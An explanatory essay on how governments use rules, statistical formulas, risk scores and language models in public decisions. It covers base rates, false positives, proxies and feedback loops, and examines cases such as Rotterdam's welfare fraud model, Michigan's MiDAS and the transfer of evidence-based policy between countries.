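# Algorithmic decision tools in public policy: how oversimplified systems cause harm and affect public trust

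## What does it mean to base public decisions on data and formulas?

Governments make very large numbers of decisions that affect people. They work out pensions, check benefit claims, rank patients and pupils for scarce help, and choose which dams to build and which programmes to fund. An official can make these decisions by judgment, or the government can fix a procedure in advance for collecting certain facts, combining them in a set way and acting on the result. The procedure may be a table in a statute, a statistical formula or a computer program, and it need not involve artificial intelligence. The practice is older than AI, according to *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Parliament of Australia inquiry into AI, which also cites a 2024 study that found it in every portfolio of the New South Wales state government.

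The Australian parliamentarians count an administrative decision as automated if a computer system does any of the work, even if it only gathers facts. This definition is rather broad, because it matters a great deal whether the system or an official makes the final decision. In the narrower sense, an *automated decision* is one that a computer system makes about a person with no human judgment of the individual case. *Decision support* gives a score, flag or recommendation to an official, who formally decides.

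### Policies and cases

Governments use formulas both to choose policies for everyone and to decide individual cases. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, by the historian Theodore Porter (1996), gives an early example of the first use. Under a US flood control act of 1936, no flood-control project could go ahead until the Army Corps of Engineers had found that its benefits exceeded its costs. This calculation helped decide whether a river got a dam. In individual cases, a formula might be used to work out how much a pensioner is due or whether a benefit claim needs a second look.

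*Evidence-based policy* means choosing policies by measured results, such as trials, evaluations and statistics. A ministry that wants to know whether job coaching works might offer it in forty towns chosen at random, withhold it in forty others, and compare employment a year later. The comparison gives an average effect, which may justify paying for coaching nationally. But it doesn't show whether coaching will help a particular jobseeker, or whether it is fair to cut her benefit if she refuses it.

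The levels overlap, often in the software. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, programmers who have to turn a vague rule into code sometimes make their own judgment calls and so take over the power to define policy.

### Four kinds of tool

*Fixed rules run by computer* are the oldest kind. People write the rule, and a program applies it to each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), which advises Australian federal agencies, gives as its standard example a system that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation. Rules can also be much more elaborate. Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme for older people, uses a rules-based algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* describes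 it as one of several attempts to hand part of a welfare decision to a computer. Human assessors still take part, but the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) told the federal parliament in 2026 that they must accept the result the tool generates. If so, the funding decision is automated in the narrow sense.

A *statistical formula* weights and combines several measurable features to estimate something that officials cannot observe directly. Governments often use such formulas to estimate household poverty, since many have no reliable record of what poor families earn. According to the LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, an account of research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, uses administrative data to sort households into classes that inform decisions about who can receive welfare. Cordella and Gualdi worry that, in carrying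 out a policy, such a system can also change what the government counts as poverty and whom it regards as deserving.

A *risk score* is a number estimating how likely a person or case is to have some property, such as an error in a claim. For the scores that matter most here, software learns from past cases which features tended to go with the property, then scores new cases. Since May 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The model is decision support because it refers the riskiest requests to a caseworker. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP found the model about three times as good at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. DWP also found that it sent too many claimants aged 45 and over,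 and too many non-UK nationals, for review. Of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, the department had enough data to test only age, so these results don't show how the model treats disabled claimants, for example.

Statistical formulas and risk scores are not sharply distinct, because analysts may estimate a formula's weights from past data too. In practice they differ by degree, in how far people chose the weights and whether an outsider could read them directly.

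*Language models*, programs that process and produce text, are the newest of these tools, and governments mostly use them to summarise evidence. The UK's Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison, which the government emphasised, slightly favours Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a given one. Consult's lead is smaller on the F1 score, a common measure of agreement that gives a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79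 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

Consult makes no decisions, and civil servants must review its output, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the UK technology department's official record of the tool. Demand for it exceeds capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) invites teams to join a waiting list before a full rollout in 2027. Across countries, though, older tools still dominate. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* examined 200 government uses of AI and described long-standing rules-based systems, selective use of machine learning and limited use of generative AI. There were fewer examples in policymaking than in public services and internal operations.

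### Why governments adopt them

The most obvious reason to base public decisions on data and formulas is workload. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). No department could deliberate over each payment. Cost is a related reason. The OECD quotes an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the UK and save the equivalent of 1,200 person-years of work annually. That saving is modest despite the high percentage, since DWP had 3,100 of its own staff on a single programme of benefit reviews by April 2024.

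Fraud adds political pressure. DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion in the year to 2026, or 3.2% of what it spent on benefits, including honest mistakes and its own errors as well as fraud. The National Audit Office notes that auditors have qualified their opinion on the department's accounts for 37 years running because of fraud and error. The government has awarded DWP £6.7 billion over nine years to tackle the problem, on the understanding that this would bring savings, and the official budget forecasts already include them. DWP therefore has strong reasons to check more claims and to look for cheaper ways of checking them. Algorithms have so far contributed a small part of the savings. The model for Universal Credit advances had saved an estimated £4.4 million, while DWP put its savings from all counter-fraud activity between April 2022 and March 2025 at £4.5 billion.

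Consistency is a good argument for automating decisions. Two caseworkers can reach different answers on identical facts, and so can one caseworker on different days, whereas a program applies the same rule every time. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to explain that a decision can be arbitrary in two ways. Officials may apply a rule haphazardly, or the rule itself may lack a good reason. A coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is consistent, but the rule has no good reason behind it. Automation prevents haphazard application, but it doesn't improve a bad rule and applies it to every case.

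Finally, numbers look impartial. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995, republished 2020), the best-known account of why officials need that appearance, argues that professions and agencies turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgment and they are too weak to insist on it. This political explanation differs from the usual one, which attributes the prestige of numbers to their success in the natural sciences.

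His evidence is historical, and the 1996 article sets out the main cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone mislead and that the public should rely on professional interpretation. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence and pressed for standard categories, and the accountants largely lost. The Army Corps of Engineers came under similar pressure. Utility companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as interference in their business, attacked its benefit figures at congressional hearings, and the Corps had to spell out its methods. The Corps then fought with the rival Bureau of Reclamation for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The agencies measured costs and benefits differently and got contradictory results. Uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another such dispute.

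The cost-benefit formula gained authority because nobody would accept the agencies' word, which does not show that its answers were right. Porter does not conclude that judgment would be better. He imagines a tax system in which experts decide what each citizen pays, and grants that they might do better than the rules, but he thinks people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. His cases come mostly from the United States, where political power is unusually scattered, and they may fit other countries less well. Still, a benefits department with 37 years of qualified accounts is in a fairly similar position to the Corps at those hearings. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) attributes the turn to algorithms to the same search for objectivity, after a long record of biased and corrupt human decisions, and warns that these tools are not always as impartial as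 people assume.

### Thresholds, errors and trust

A risk score affects decisions only once someone sets a *threshold*, the score above which the agency treats a case differently, for example by investigating it. Sometimes the budget determines the threshold. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, model an agency that ranks people in categories and serves them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose a city has 100 homes, with 60 people in the most urgent category, 80 in the next and 200 in the third. Everyone in the top category gets a home. The 80 people in the second compete for the remaining 40, so each has a one in two chance, and the third category gets nothing. If 20 more people join the top category, the chance in the second falls to one in four, although nothing about those 80 people has changed. Moon and Guha show that under such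 ranking the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink. An agency can instead reserve a share of the homes for each category, which avoids the sharp cut-off but leaves some of the most urgent cases unserved.

A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest claimant marked as suspect. In 2024–25, DWP's programme of targeted reviews found that 20% of the claims it examined were incorrect, so four in five people reviewed had a correct claim. A random sample of claims had a higher error rate, 24%, but it counted mistakes as small as 10p, while the targeted reviews looked for larger sums. A false positive does more harm when it stops a claimant's payment than when it leads only to a phone call.

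The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the property in question. DWP estimates that it overpays 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims and 2 in 100 State Pension claims. The lower the base rate, the larger the share of innocent people among those an equally accurate test flags. The 21 in 100 includes claimants who made an honest mistake and claimants the department itself paid wrongly, so it is not the share who cheat.

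Agencies can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites school rankings that count exam passes above a certain grade, a method that makes sense only if marks in all subjects are equivalent. "Proxy" can also mean a feature that indirectly reveals a protected trait, as a postcode may reveal ethnicity even when nobody has recorded it.

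The *burden of proof* is the duty to show that a claim, debt or accusation is right or wrong. When a system flags a claim, either the agency must show that it is wrong or the claimant must show that it is right. Making claimants prove their case can ruin people who have lost their papers, as many Dutch parents found when the tax authority demanded back their childcare benefits.

In the lecture, O'Neill also distinguishes trust, which is people's willingness to rely on an institution, from trustworthiness, which is whether the institution deserves that reliance. Polls measure trust and are poor evidence of trustworthiness. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents distrusted a sound measles vaccine. An agency can therefore run a bad system for years without losing public trust, and people can distrust a good system, so showing how a failure affected trust requires separate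 evidence.

### When a simple rule is too simple

Every rule leaves things out, but a rule is *oversimplified* when it leaves out something that changes the right answer for many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme was oversimplified because it calculated welfare debts as though people had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Many recipients had irregular work, and their entitlement depended on when they earned the money. The form that collects information for a rule can also leave out something important. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts an American case in which a system for allocating home carers included a question about whether the applicant had any foot problems. The assessor entered that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. Any caseworker could have seen that this was absurd, but the form had no place to record it. A form is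 oversimplified if it fails in the same way for a whole class of disabled applicants, not just in one odd case.

A short formula is not necessarily a bad one. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a research competition, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well machine learning could predict outcomes such as eviction, layoff and school grades from earlier survey answers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the complex models performed about as well as simple benchmarks built on a few well-chosen facts. It recommends simple predictions as the standard point of comparison, partly because they cost much less to run. Adding variables does not guarantee a better answer, and it makes a rule harder to explain and check.

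Britain's State Pension uses a short rule, based mainly on a person's age and the number of qualifying years on their National Insurance record. DWP overpays it at a lower rate than any other benefit, but still pays 7 in 100 pension claims incorrectly, mostly too little. The largest cause of underpayment is errors in contribution records, mainly missing entries for a scheme that ran from 1978 to 2010 to protect the pensions of people who stayed at home to care for others. Adding terms to the formula would not help those pensioners. DWP and the tax authority have had to look for people with gaps in their records and invite them to apply for a correction.

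## How does a simple rule or score produce wrong decisions?

Britain's pension underpayments come mostly from gaps in the records. Many other wrong decisions start with the rule or score itself, which may measure something other than what officials care about, rest on misleading data, or lead people to change their behaviour. Even a score with none of these faults will flag many people who have done nothing wrong.

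### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims, of which 300 are wrong. It buys a tool that catches 80% of the wrong claims and also flags 10% of the correct ones. The tool flags 240 wrong claims and 970 correct ones, so about four in five of the people it flags did nothing wrong. It also misses 60 wrong claims.

The tool finds more than six times as many wrong claims as random checks would, since an agency that checked 1,210 claims at random would find about 36 wrong ones. But most of the claims it flags are correct, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group is bigger than most of a small one. The calculation is quicker in odds. Before any check, the odds that a claim is wrong are 300 to 9,700. The tool is eight times as likely to flag a wrong claim as a correct one, so a flag multiplies those odds by eight, to roughly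 one to four. A different threshold changes the multiplier, and a different base rate changes the starting odds.

| Setting | Wrong claims in 10,000 | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Correct claims as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (catches 80%, wrongly flags 10%) | 300 | 240 | 970 | 80% |
| Stricter threshold (catches 50%, wrongly flags 2%) | 300 | 150 | 194 | 56% |
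| Looser threshold (catches 95%, wrongly flags 30%) | 300 | 285 | 2,910 | 91% |
| Lower base rate, original threshold | 100 | 80 | 990 | 93% |
| Higher base rate, original threshold | 2,100 | 1,680 | 790 | 32% |

The stricter threshold avoids flagging most innocent claimants but misses half of the wrong claims. As the threshold is loosened, more innocent people are flagged for each additional wrong claim found. Going from the strict setting to the original one finds 90 more wrong claims and flags 776 more correct ones, or about nine innocent people for each extra wrong claim. Going on to the loose setting finds only 45 more and flags 43 innocent people for each. No setting removes both kinds of error, so whoever picks the threshold, even a data analyst, is making a policy decision about how many honest claimants the agency will trouble to find one wrong claim.

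The base rate matters just as much, and it is disputed. According to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, consulting firms that often sell the software put welfare fraud at nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors put it between 0.2% and 0.4%. These are shares of spending, but if the shares of claims were similar, 70% of the people our tool flagged would be innocent on the consultants' figure and about 98% on the auditors'. If the auditors are right, an agency that believes the consultants will buy a tool expecting far better results than it will get.

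The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a case is flagged. Of the cases that Denmark's national data-mining unit flags, Copenhagen selects only 13% for further investigation. This filter protects many innocent people, but it also suggests that the city's investigators found the flags of little use.

### Measuring the wrong thing

In the example, somebody knew which claims were wrong. But governments often want to predict outcomes that nobody can observe directly, so developers have to train the tool on a proxy. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool to help decide whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment. According to *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of such tools, it actually predicts whether the child will go into foster care or the county will receive several reports about the family within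 two years. Both events depend on what neighbours, teachers and officials do. A family will therefore look dangerous if people often report it and safe if nobody does, however the parents treat the child.

The same critique describes ImpactPro, a commercial tool meant to select the patients with the greatest medical need for extra help. The tool predicts healthcare costs rather than need. Patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who get it easily, so the tool ranks them as healthier. Predicting costs more accurately would not help these patients.

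A tool can optimize for the wrong target for years without anyone noticing, because it may do well by its own measure. The American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms* cites research by Jacob Goldin and co-authors showing that older methods of choosing which American taxpayers to audit disproportionately picked Black taxpayers, even when auditing other people would have uncovered more unpaid tax.

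Sometimes the goal of a tool is vague. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months observing a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, they point out that public agencies define outcomes such as "risk" and "need" poorly and inconsistently. A developer can't train a model on a vague word, so they have to pick something in the database to represent it, and in doing so decide a question that officials had left open.

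### Records of whom officials chose to check

Even with the right target, an agency learns the outcome only for the cases that somebody looked into, which economists call the selective labels problem. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, 2024) describe it in American bail decisions, where researchers can see whether a defendant skipped court or was arrested again only if the judge released him. The problem also affects tax audits. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*) study Italian sole traders and have to train their predictions on the returns that auditors chose to examine.

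A score can also understate a danger because people already act to reduce it. Wang and colleagues describe a model for predicting hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that trusted the score and sent them home would have taken away the care that kept them safe.

Models also make errors when conditions differ from those in their training data. American courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a violent crime before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. The tool's warnings greatly overstate the danger in those places, and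 judges detain too many people. This is the base-rate problem shown in the table, but here the agency doesn't know its own base rate.

Time can have a similar effect. New York City had used a tool since 2003 to advise judges on whom to release before trial. When Ludwig and colleagues ran it on more recent cases, it recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. Its replacement recommended release for 83.9% of Black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants, at a setting the developers chose so that arrests and missed court dates would not rise. The old tool's age may not explain the whole gap, since the developers also built the new one differently and tuned it to release as many people as possible. Still, if their estimates are right, the city had been giving judges needlessly harsh advice about a large share of defendants, especially Black defendants.

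### How suspicion confirms itself

Selective data gets worse when an agency uses its findings to decide where to look next. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, 5% of them wrong. Inspectors check 100 claims in one and 300 in the other, and find 5 and 15 errors. If the agency ranks districts by errors found, the second looks three times as bad, so it gets more inspectors the next year, and they find still more errors. Dividing errors by checks would show that the districts have the same error rate, but this correction fails if the checks also differ in depth. An inspector who visits a claimant's home and goes through her bank statements will find mistakes that a phone call would miss.

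The Dutch tax authority had a feedback loop like this in its benefits work. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a list the authority used to monitor people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, which left a long time for evidence to accumulate in support of a weak initial suspicion.

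A decision can also cause the outcome that the score predicted. When a judge sets higher bail because a defendant looks likely to reoffend, the bail itself can make reoffending more likely, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, and the prediction then appears correct.

The standard remedy is to keep checking some cases at random. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a balance between using what an agency already knows and gathering new information. An agency that only follows past findings may miss a new tax shelter, while one that explores too much wastes its inspectors' time. Random checks also give the agency a fair sample to compare with the cases its model selects. The drawback is that most people checked at random have done nothing wrong.

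### When people respond to the measure

People also change their behaviour in response to being scored. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a wider claim in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity they are trying to monitor. A school that drills its pupils for one exam shows both effects, because the marks no longer reflect how much the pupils know and the lessons get worse.

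In a more serious example, a score proposed for allocating donated kidneys in the United States, Life Years from Transplant, would have given priority to the patients it predicted would live longest with a new kidney. Wang and colleagues explain that this would have weakened patients' reason to look after their kidneys, because someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. Fortunately, people saw this problem before the score was in use, and it was one reason the proposal was dropped.

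Some people are better able than others to give answers that improve their score. COMPAS, a risk tool used by American courts, asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be treated roughly "just to send them a clear message". The safe answer is easy to guess, especially with a good lawyer's help. People who don't realise that their answers affect their score are more likely to answer honestly.

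### A spreadsheet and a model with 315 inputs

Two Dutch systems for finding welfare fraud, one simple and one complex, show these problems. The simple one, the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), was a spreadsheet with a short program that sorted benefit claimants by risk. The Dutch employment agency made it available nationally more than two decades ago, and over a hundred municipalities used it. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* reconstructs the calculation. The indicators included working as a taxi driver, level of education and living in a low-income neighbourhood. No scientific evidence supported the weights given to the indicators, and some indicators, such as a "risk neighbourhood", depended on someone's subjective view.

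High scores often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits. The scorecard was used on hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody outside had ever validated it, so it is impossible to say how often it was wrong or whether it did better than chance. National use ended in 2020, and internal emails show that officials were worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal. Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same calculation in a different program, DPS-Matrix. Four agreed to stop after reporters contacted them.

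More data and a proper statistical method might not have fixed the scorecard. Rotterdam used both from 2017 to 2021, when it ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine learning model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. The model used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine yes-or-no questions, and added up the results into a score between 0 and 1. The city referred people in the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, and investigators looked into about 1,000 a year on average.

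Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. To isolate the effect of a characteristic, they copied the data twice, changed that characteristic for everyone in each copy, and compared the scores. When everyone struggled with Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone was fluent. Being a woman raised the chance of a flag by a quarter. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how these effects add up. Its example is a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th, more than 10,000 places too low to be investigated. A woman who is otherwise identical ranks 4,542 places higher. Two children, the end of a long relationship and trouble paying the bills move her up another 7,360 places, enough to put her in the top tenth.

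These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether the groups it singled out broke the rules more often, because the city would not release the results of past investigations. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model, with its 315 inputs, was only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found one in perhaps 32%, and about two in three investigations would have found no breach. With the same base rate, the hypothetical tool in the last row of the table is wrong about only one in three of the people it flags.

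Much of the trouble came from what the model was trained to predict. The city trained it on 12,707 people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes, such as failing to report a change of circumstances in time, under a rule that many recipients didn't understand. Someone with poor Dutch is more likely to get a form wrong, so the model could find a real link between poor Dutch and breaches of the rules. The city then treated that link as a reason to suspect fraud. Adding another 300 inputs would only have helped the model predict the same mix of cheating and mistakes more accurately.

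Rotterdam's label lumped mistakes together with fraud. This made sense for the city's stated aim of finding out-of-date information quickly, before people received too much or too little for a long time. Given that aim, the natural response to a high score is a letter or an offer of help with the form, yet in some of these investigations officials searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

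The data had other faults. About half of the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21% in the random sample, because it included people officials had investigated after anonymous tips or in sweeps of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips lead to more findings than sweeps, and tips are more often about women, a model will associate being a woman with fraud. The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most influential input, and being young raised the score.

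Some inputs lost their meaning before they reached the model. Caseworkers could write general comments in one field, and the software recorded any comment as a 1 and a blank as a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as a comment saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the comments would be used to calculate a fraud score. Half of the people had a 0 for native language, and the city could not explain what the 0 meant.

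Rotterdam deserves some credit for being the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its code, and for finding similar biases in its own tests. It changed the variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and concluded that no version could be entirely free of bias. By then, hundreds of people had lost their benefits after the model gave them high scores, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

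### Should governments presume against prediction?

Wang and colleagues think that failures like these are inherent in *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool.

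They argue that governments and companies justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and that the public accepts them on that basis. A system that doesn't deliver on these promises is therefore illegitimate by its owners' own standard, whatever else one thinks makes power legitimate. Seven flaws make the promises hard to keep. Proxies, mismatched data, differences in performance between groups and strategic behaviour all recur in the cases above. The other three are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that people's lives are hard to predict at all, and that a proper system for challenging decisions would use up most of the money that automation saves.

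Perhaps the most important of these problems is that an accurate prediction may not show which decision will help. A college might correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because of a move to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. Defenders of prediction, including Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, say that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the choice doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this. Decisions about bail, loans and medical treatment all change the outcome being predicted.

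Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, which has access to 137 facts about a defendant, was hardly better at predicting reoffending than a simple formula that used two. Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis to hundreds of American hospitals. Such tools are usually measured by the chance that they rank a random patient who has the condition above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had claimed between 0.76 and 0.83, but an independent study found 0.63.

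Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each of the eight systems. They conclude that governments should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, which would move the burden of proof from campaigners to those who want to use the tool. In the published version (2024), they say that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

The evidence is weaker than the total of 56 findings suggests. Many are only partial, resting on a closely related system or on the authors' own analysis. Some of the flaws are so general that almost any procedure would have them; interview panels and exams also rely on proxies. We can't tell from a flaw's presence how large it is or whether the alternative has a larger one. The presumption would also miss some failures. It doesn't cover the fraud scorecard, because people chose the weights by hand,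 or Australia's Robodebt, which relied on averaging people's income.

The strongest reply, from Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, is that the people now making these decisions are often very bad at ranking cases. In New York City data, judges jailed about 10% of defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of a group with a four in five chance of failing to appear in court. A simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut detentions by up to 40% without any increase in crime or missed court dates. They cautiously assume that judges using such a tool would achieve a quarter of this, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. At an average of 115 days per detention and $300 a day in costs the city could actually avoid, the savings would be $34.5 million. A tool that cost less than this would pay for itself, even without counting the benefit to defendants of being free. They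 find the same pattern in medical testing, workplace inspections and college course placement.

They limit the claim to algorithms that developers have built carefully for the right purpose, and admit that bad ones can be disastrous. The New York figures also depend heavily on simulation and on assumptions about how judges will respond, and Ludwig runs the research centre that helped the city update its tool. But they ask for more research and testing rather than immediate use, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' position than the titles suggest. Both sides want evidence before a government relies on a tool, but they disagree about how often that evidence will be favourable.

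Johnson and Zhang object, in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), that when American agencies share out scarce help, such as housing vouchers, an algorithm would usually replace crude categories rather than an official who considers each person carefully. Officials choose these categories by hand, and organised groups can influence them. For example, a family just under an income limit gets priority and one just over it doesn't. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that agencies could test and improve their categories, and that a well-designed formula simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning.

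Instead of improving its predictions, an agency may also be able to spend the money on seeing more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options. Suppose an employment agency wants to find the fifth of jobseekers with the worst prospects and has enough staff to interview one in five. If its predictions explain 25% of the variation in outcomes, the paper's formula implies that the interviews will reach about 44% of that group. Improving the predictions until they explain 45% would raise that to 54%, while doubling the number of interviews would raise it to 69%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave a similar pattern. Better predictions helped more than extra interviews only when the existing predictions explained almost nothing or almost everything. The agency still has to compare costs, since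 doubling the interviews may be much more expensive.

Their model assumes that a false positive does no harm, which is fair when the result is an interview with a careers adviser but clearly untrue when it is a fraud investigation. I would put most weight on this difference when judging any particular score, because a mediocre prediction can be good for deciding whom to offer help but terrible for deciding whom to accuse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose authors include all four critics, likewise treats predictions as useful only so far as they lead to better decisions.

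### One mistake, thousands of cases

Ludwig and colleagues count scale among the advantages of algorithms. A pilot programme with devoted staff often gets worse when an ordinary agency takes it over, whereas software runs the same way every time at little extra cost. But software also repeats its mistakes. A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong, and a claimant may get a correct decision from her colleague or in another town. The fraud scorecard went to more than a hundred municipalities with the same unsupported weights, so a claimant who moved from one to another would have been scored the same way.

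In principle, a shared error is easier to fix, since correcting the program corrects every future case. Henderson and colleagues argue that a formal system is easier to examine and repair than a collection of informal habits, provided the agency is open about how the system works. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and each claimant sees only their own case.

Michigan introduced its MiDAS system in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment insurance. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, recounts that over two years it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud, with no human involvement, and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. Like the labels in Rotterdam, it did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and it worked from incomplete data. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Some of the falsely accused could not get homes or jobs because of their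 damaged credit scores, and more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy. It took more than a decade of lawsuits and investigations by journalists to uncover all of the system's faults.

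## What goes wrong when a formula or thin evidence sets policy for everyone?

Michigan's system accused people one at a time, and each could in principle dispute the charge. When a government chooses a policy for a whole country, there is no individual decision to appeal. The government may also never learn that it chose badly, because once the policy covers everyone, there is no one outside it for comparison.

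### Evidence from somewhere else

The usual evidence for a policy is that it worked in another place. Jeremy Hardie and the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who wrote a practical guide to evidence-based policy, argue in *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012) that this is a weaker reason than it looks. They grant that a good randomised trial can establish that a policy worked where it was tested, but the trial doesn't establish whether that result is relevant to a decision somewhere else.

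Their best-known example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave mothers in poor families food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it, and their children became better nourished. Bangladesh introduced the same programme but, by their account, children's nutrition did not improve. In Tamil Nadu the mother decides who gets the food. In Bangladesh her mother-in-law decides, and she hadn't been taught about nutrition, so the food might go to her grown sons instead of the small children. *Making your policy work for you*, an account of a talk by Cartwright, adds that men in Bangladesh buy the household's food, so the mothers who had the lessons controlled neither what was bought nor who ate it.

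Hardie and Cartwright think the planners described the success in Tamil Nadu too narrowly. The program there worked by giving the food and the lessons to the mother, but it was also correct to say that it gave them to whoever ran the household. That broader description would have led planners in Bangladesh to the mother-in-law.

A policy can also depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. Small classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California introduced them quickly and on a large scale. California suddenly needed many more teachers, had to hire less experienced ones, and took classrooms from other activities that help children learn, and the policy failed. Hardie and Cartwright recommend imagining beforehand that a policy has failed and asking what went wrong. Doing so might have led someone in California to check whether enough teachers were available.

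A weakness of these explanations is that they all came after the policy failed. Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh differ in many ways, so it is easy to find a difference that seems to account for the failure. The mother-in-law explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require giving the food and lessons to mothers-in-law and seeing whether the children did better.

People who run trials accept much of the argument. The economist Rachel Glennerster notes that policymakers will rarely find a rigorous study of their exact question in their exact location. Her *A practical framework for evidence informed policy* describes a method, developed with Mary Ann Bates, that breaks "will this program work here?" into smaller questions based on the theory of why the program works. Policymakers can then use different kinds of evidence to answer each one. In the nutrition case, foreign trials might show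 whether lessons lead people to feed children better, and a cheap local survey could show who controls the food. Apolitical's *The replication puzzle* takes a similar position, arguing that a trial can still be useful outside its own setting but has no special privilege there over other evidence.

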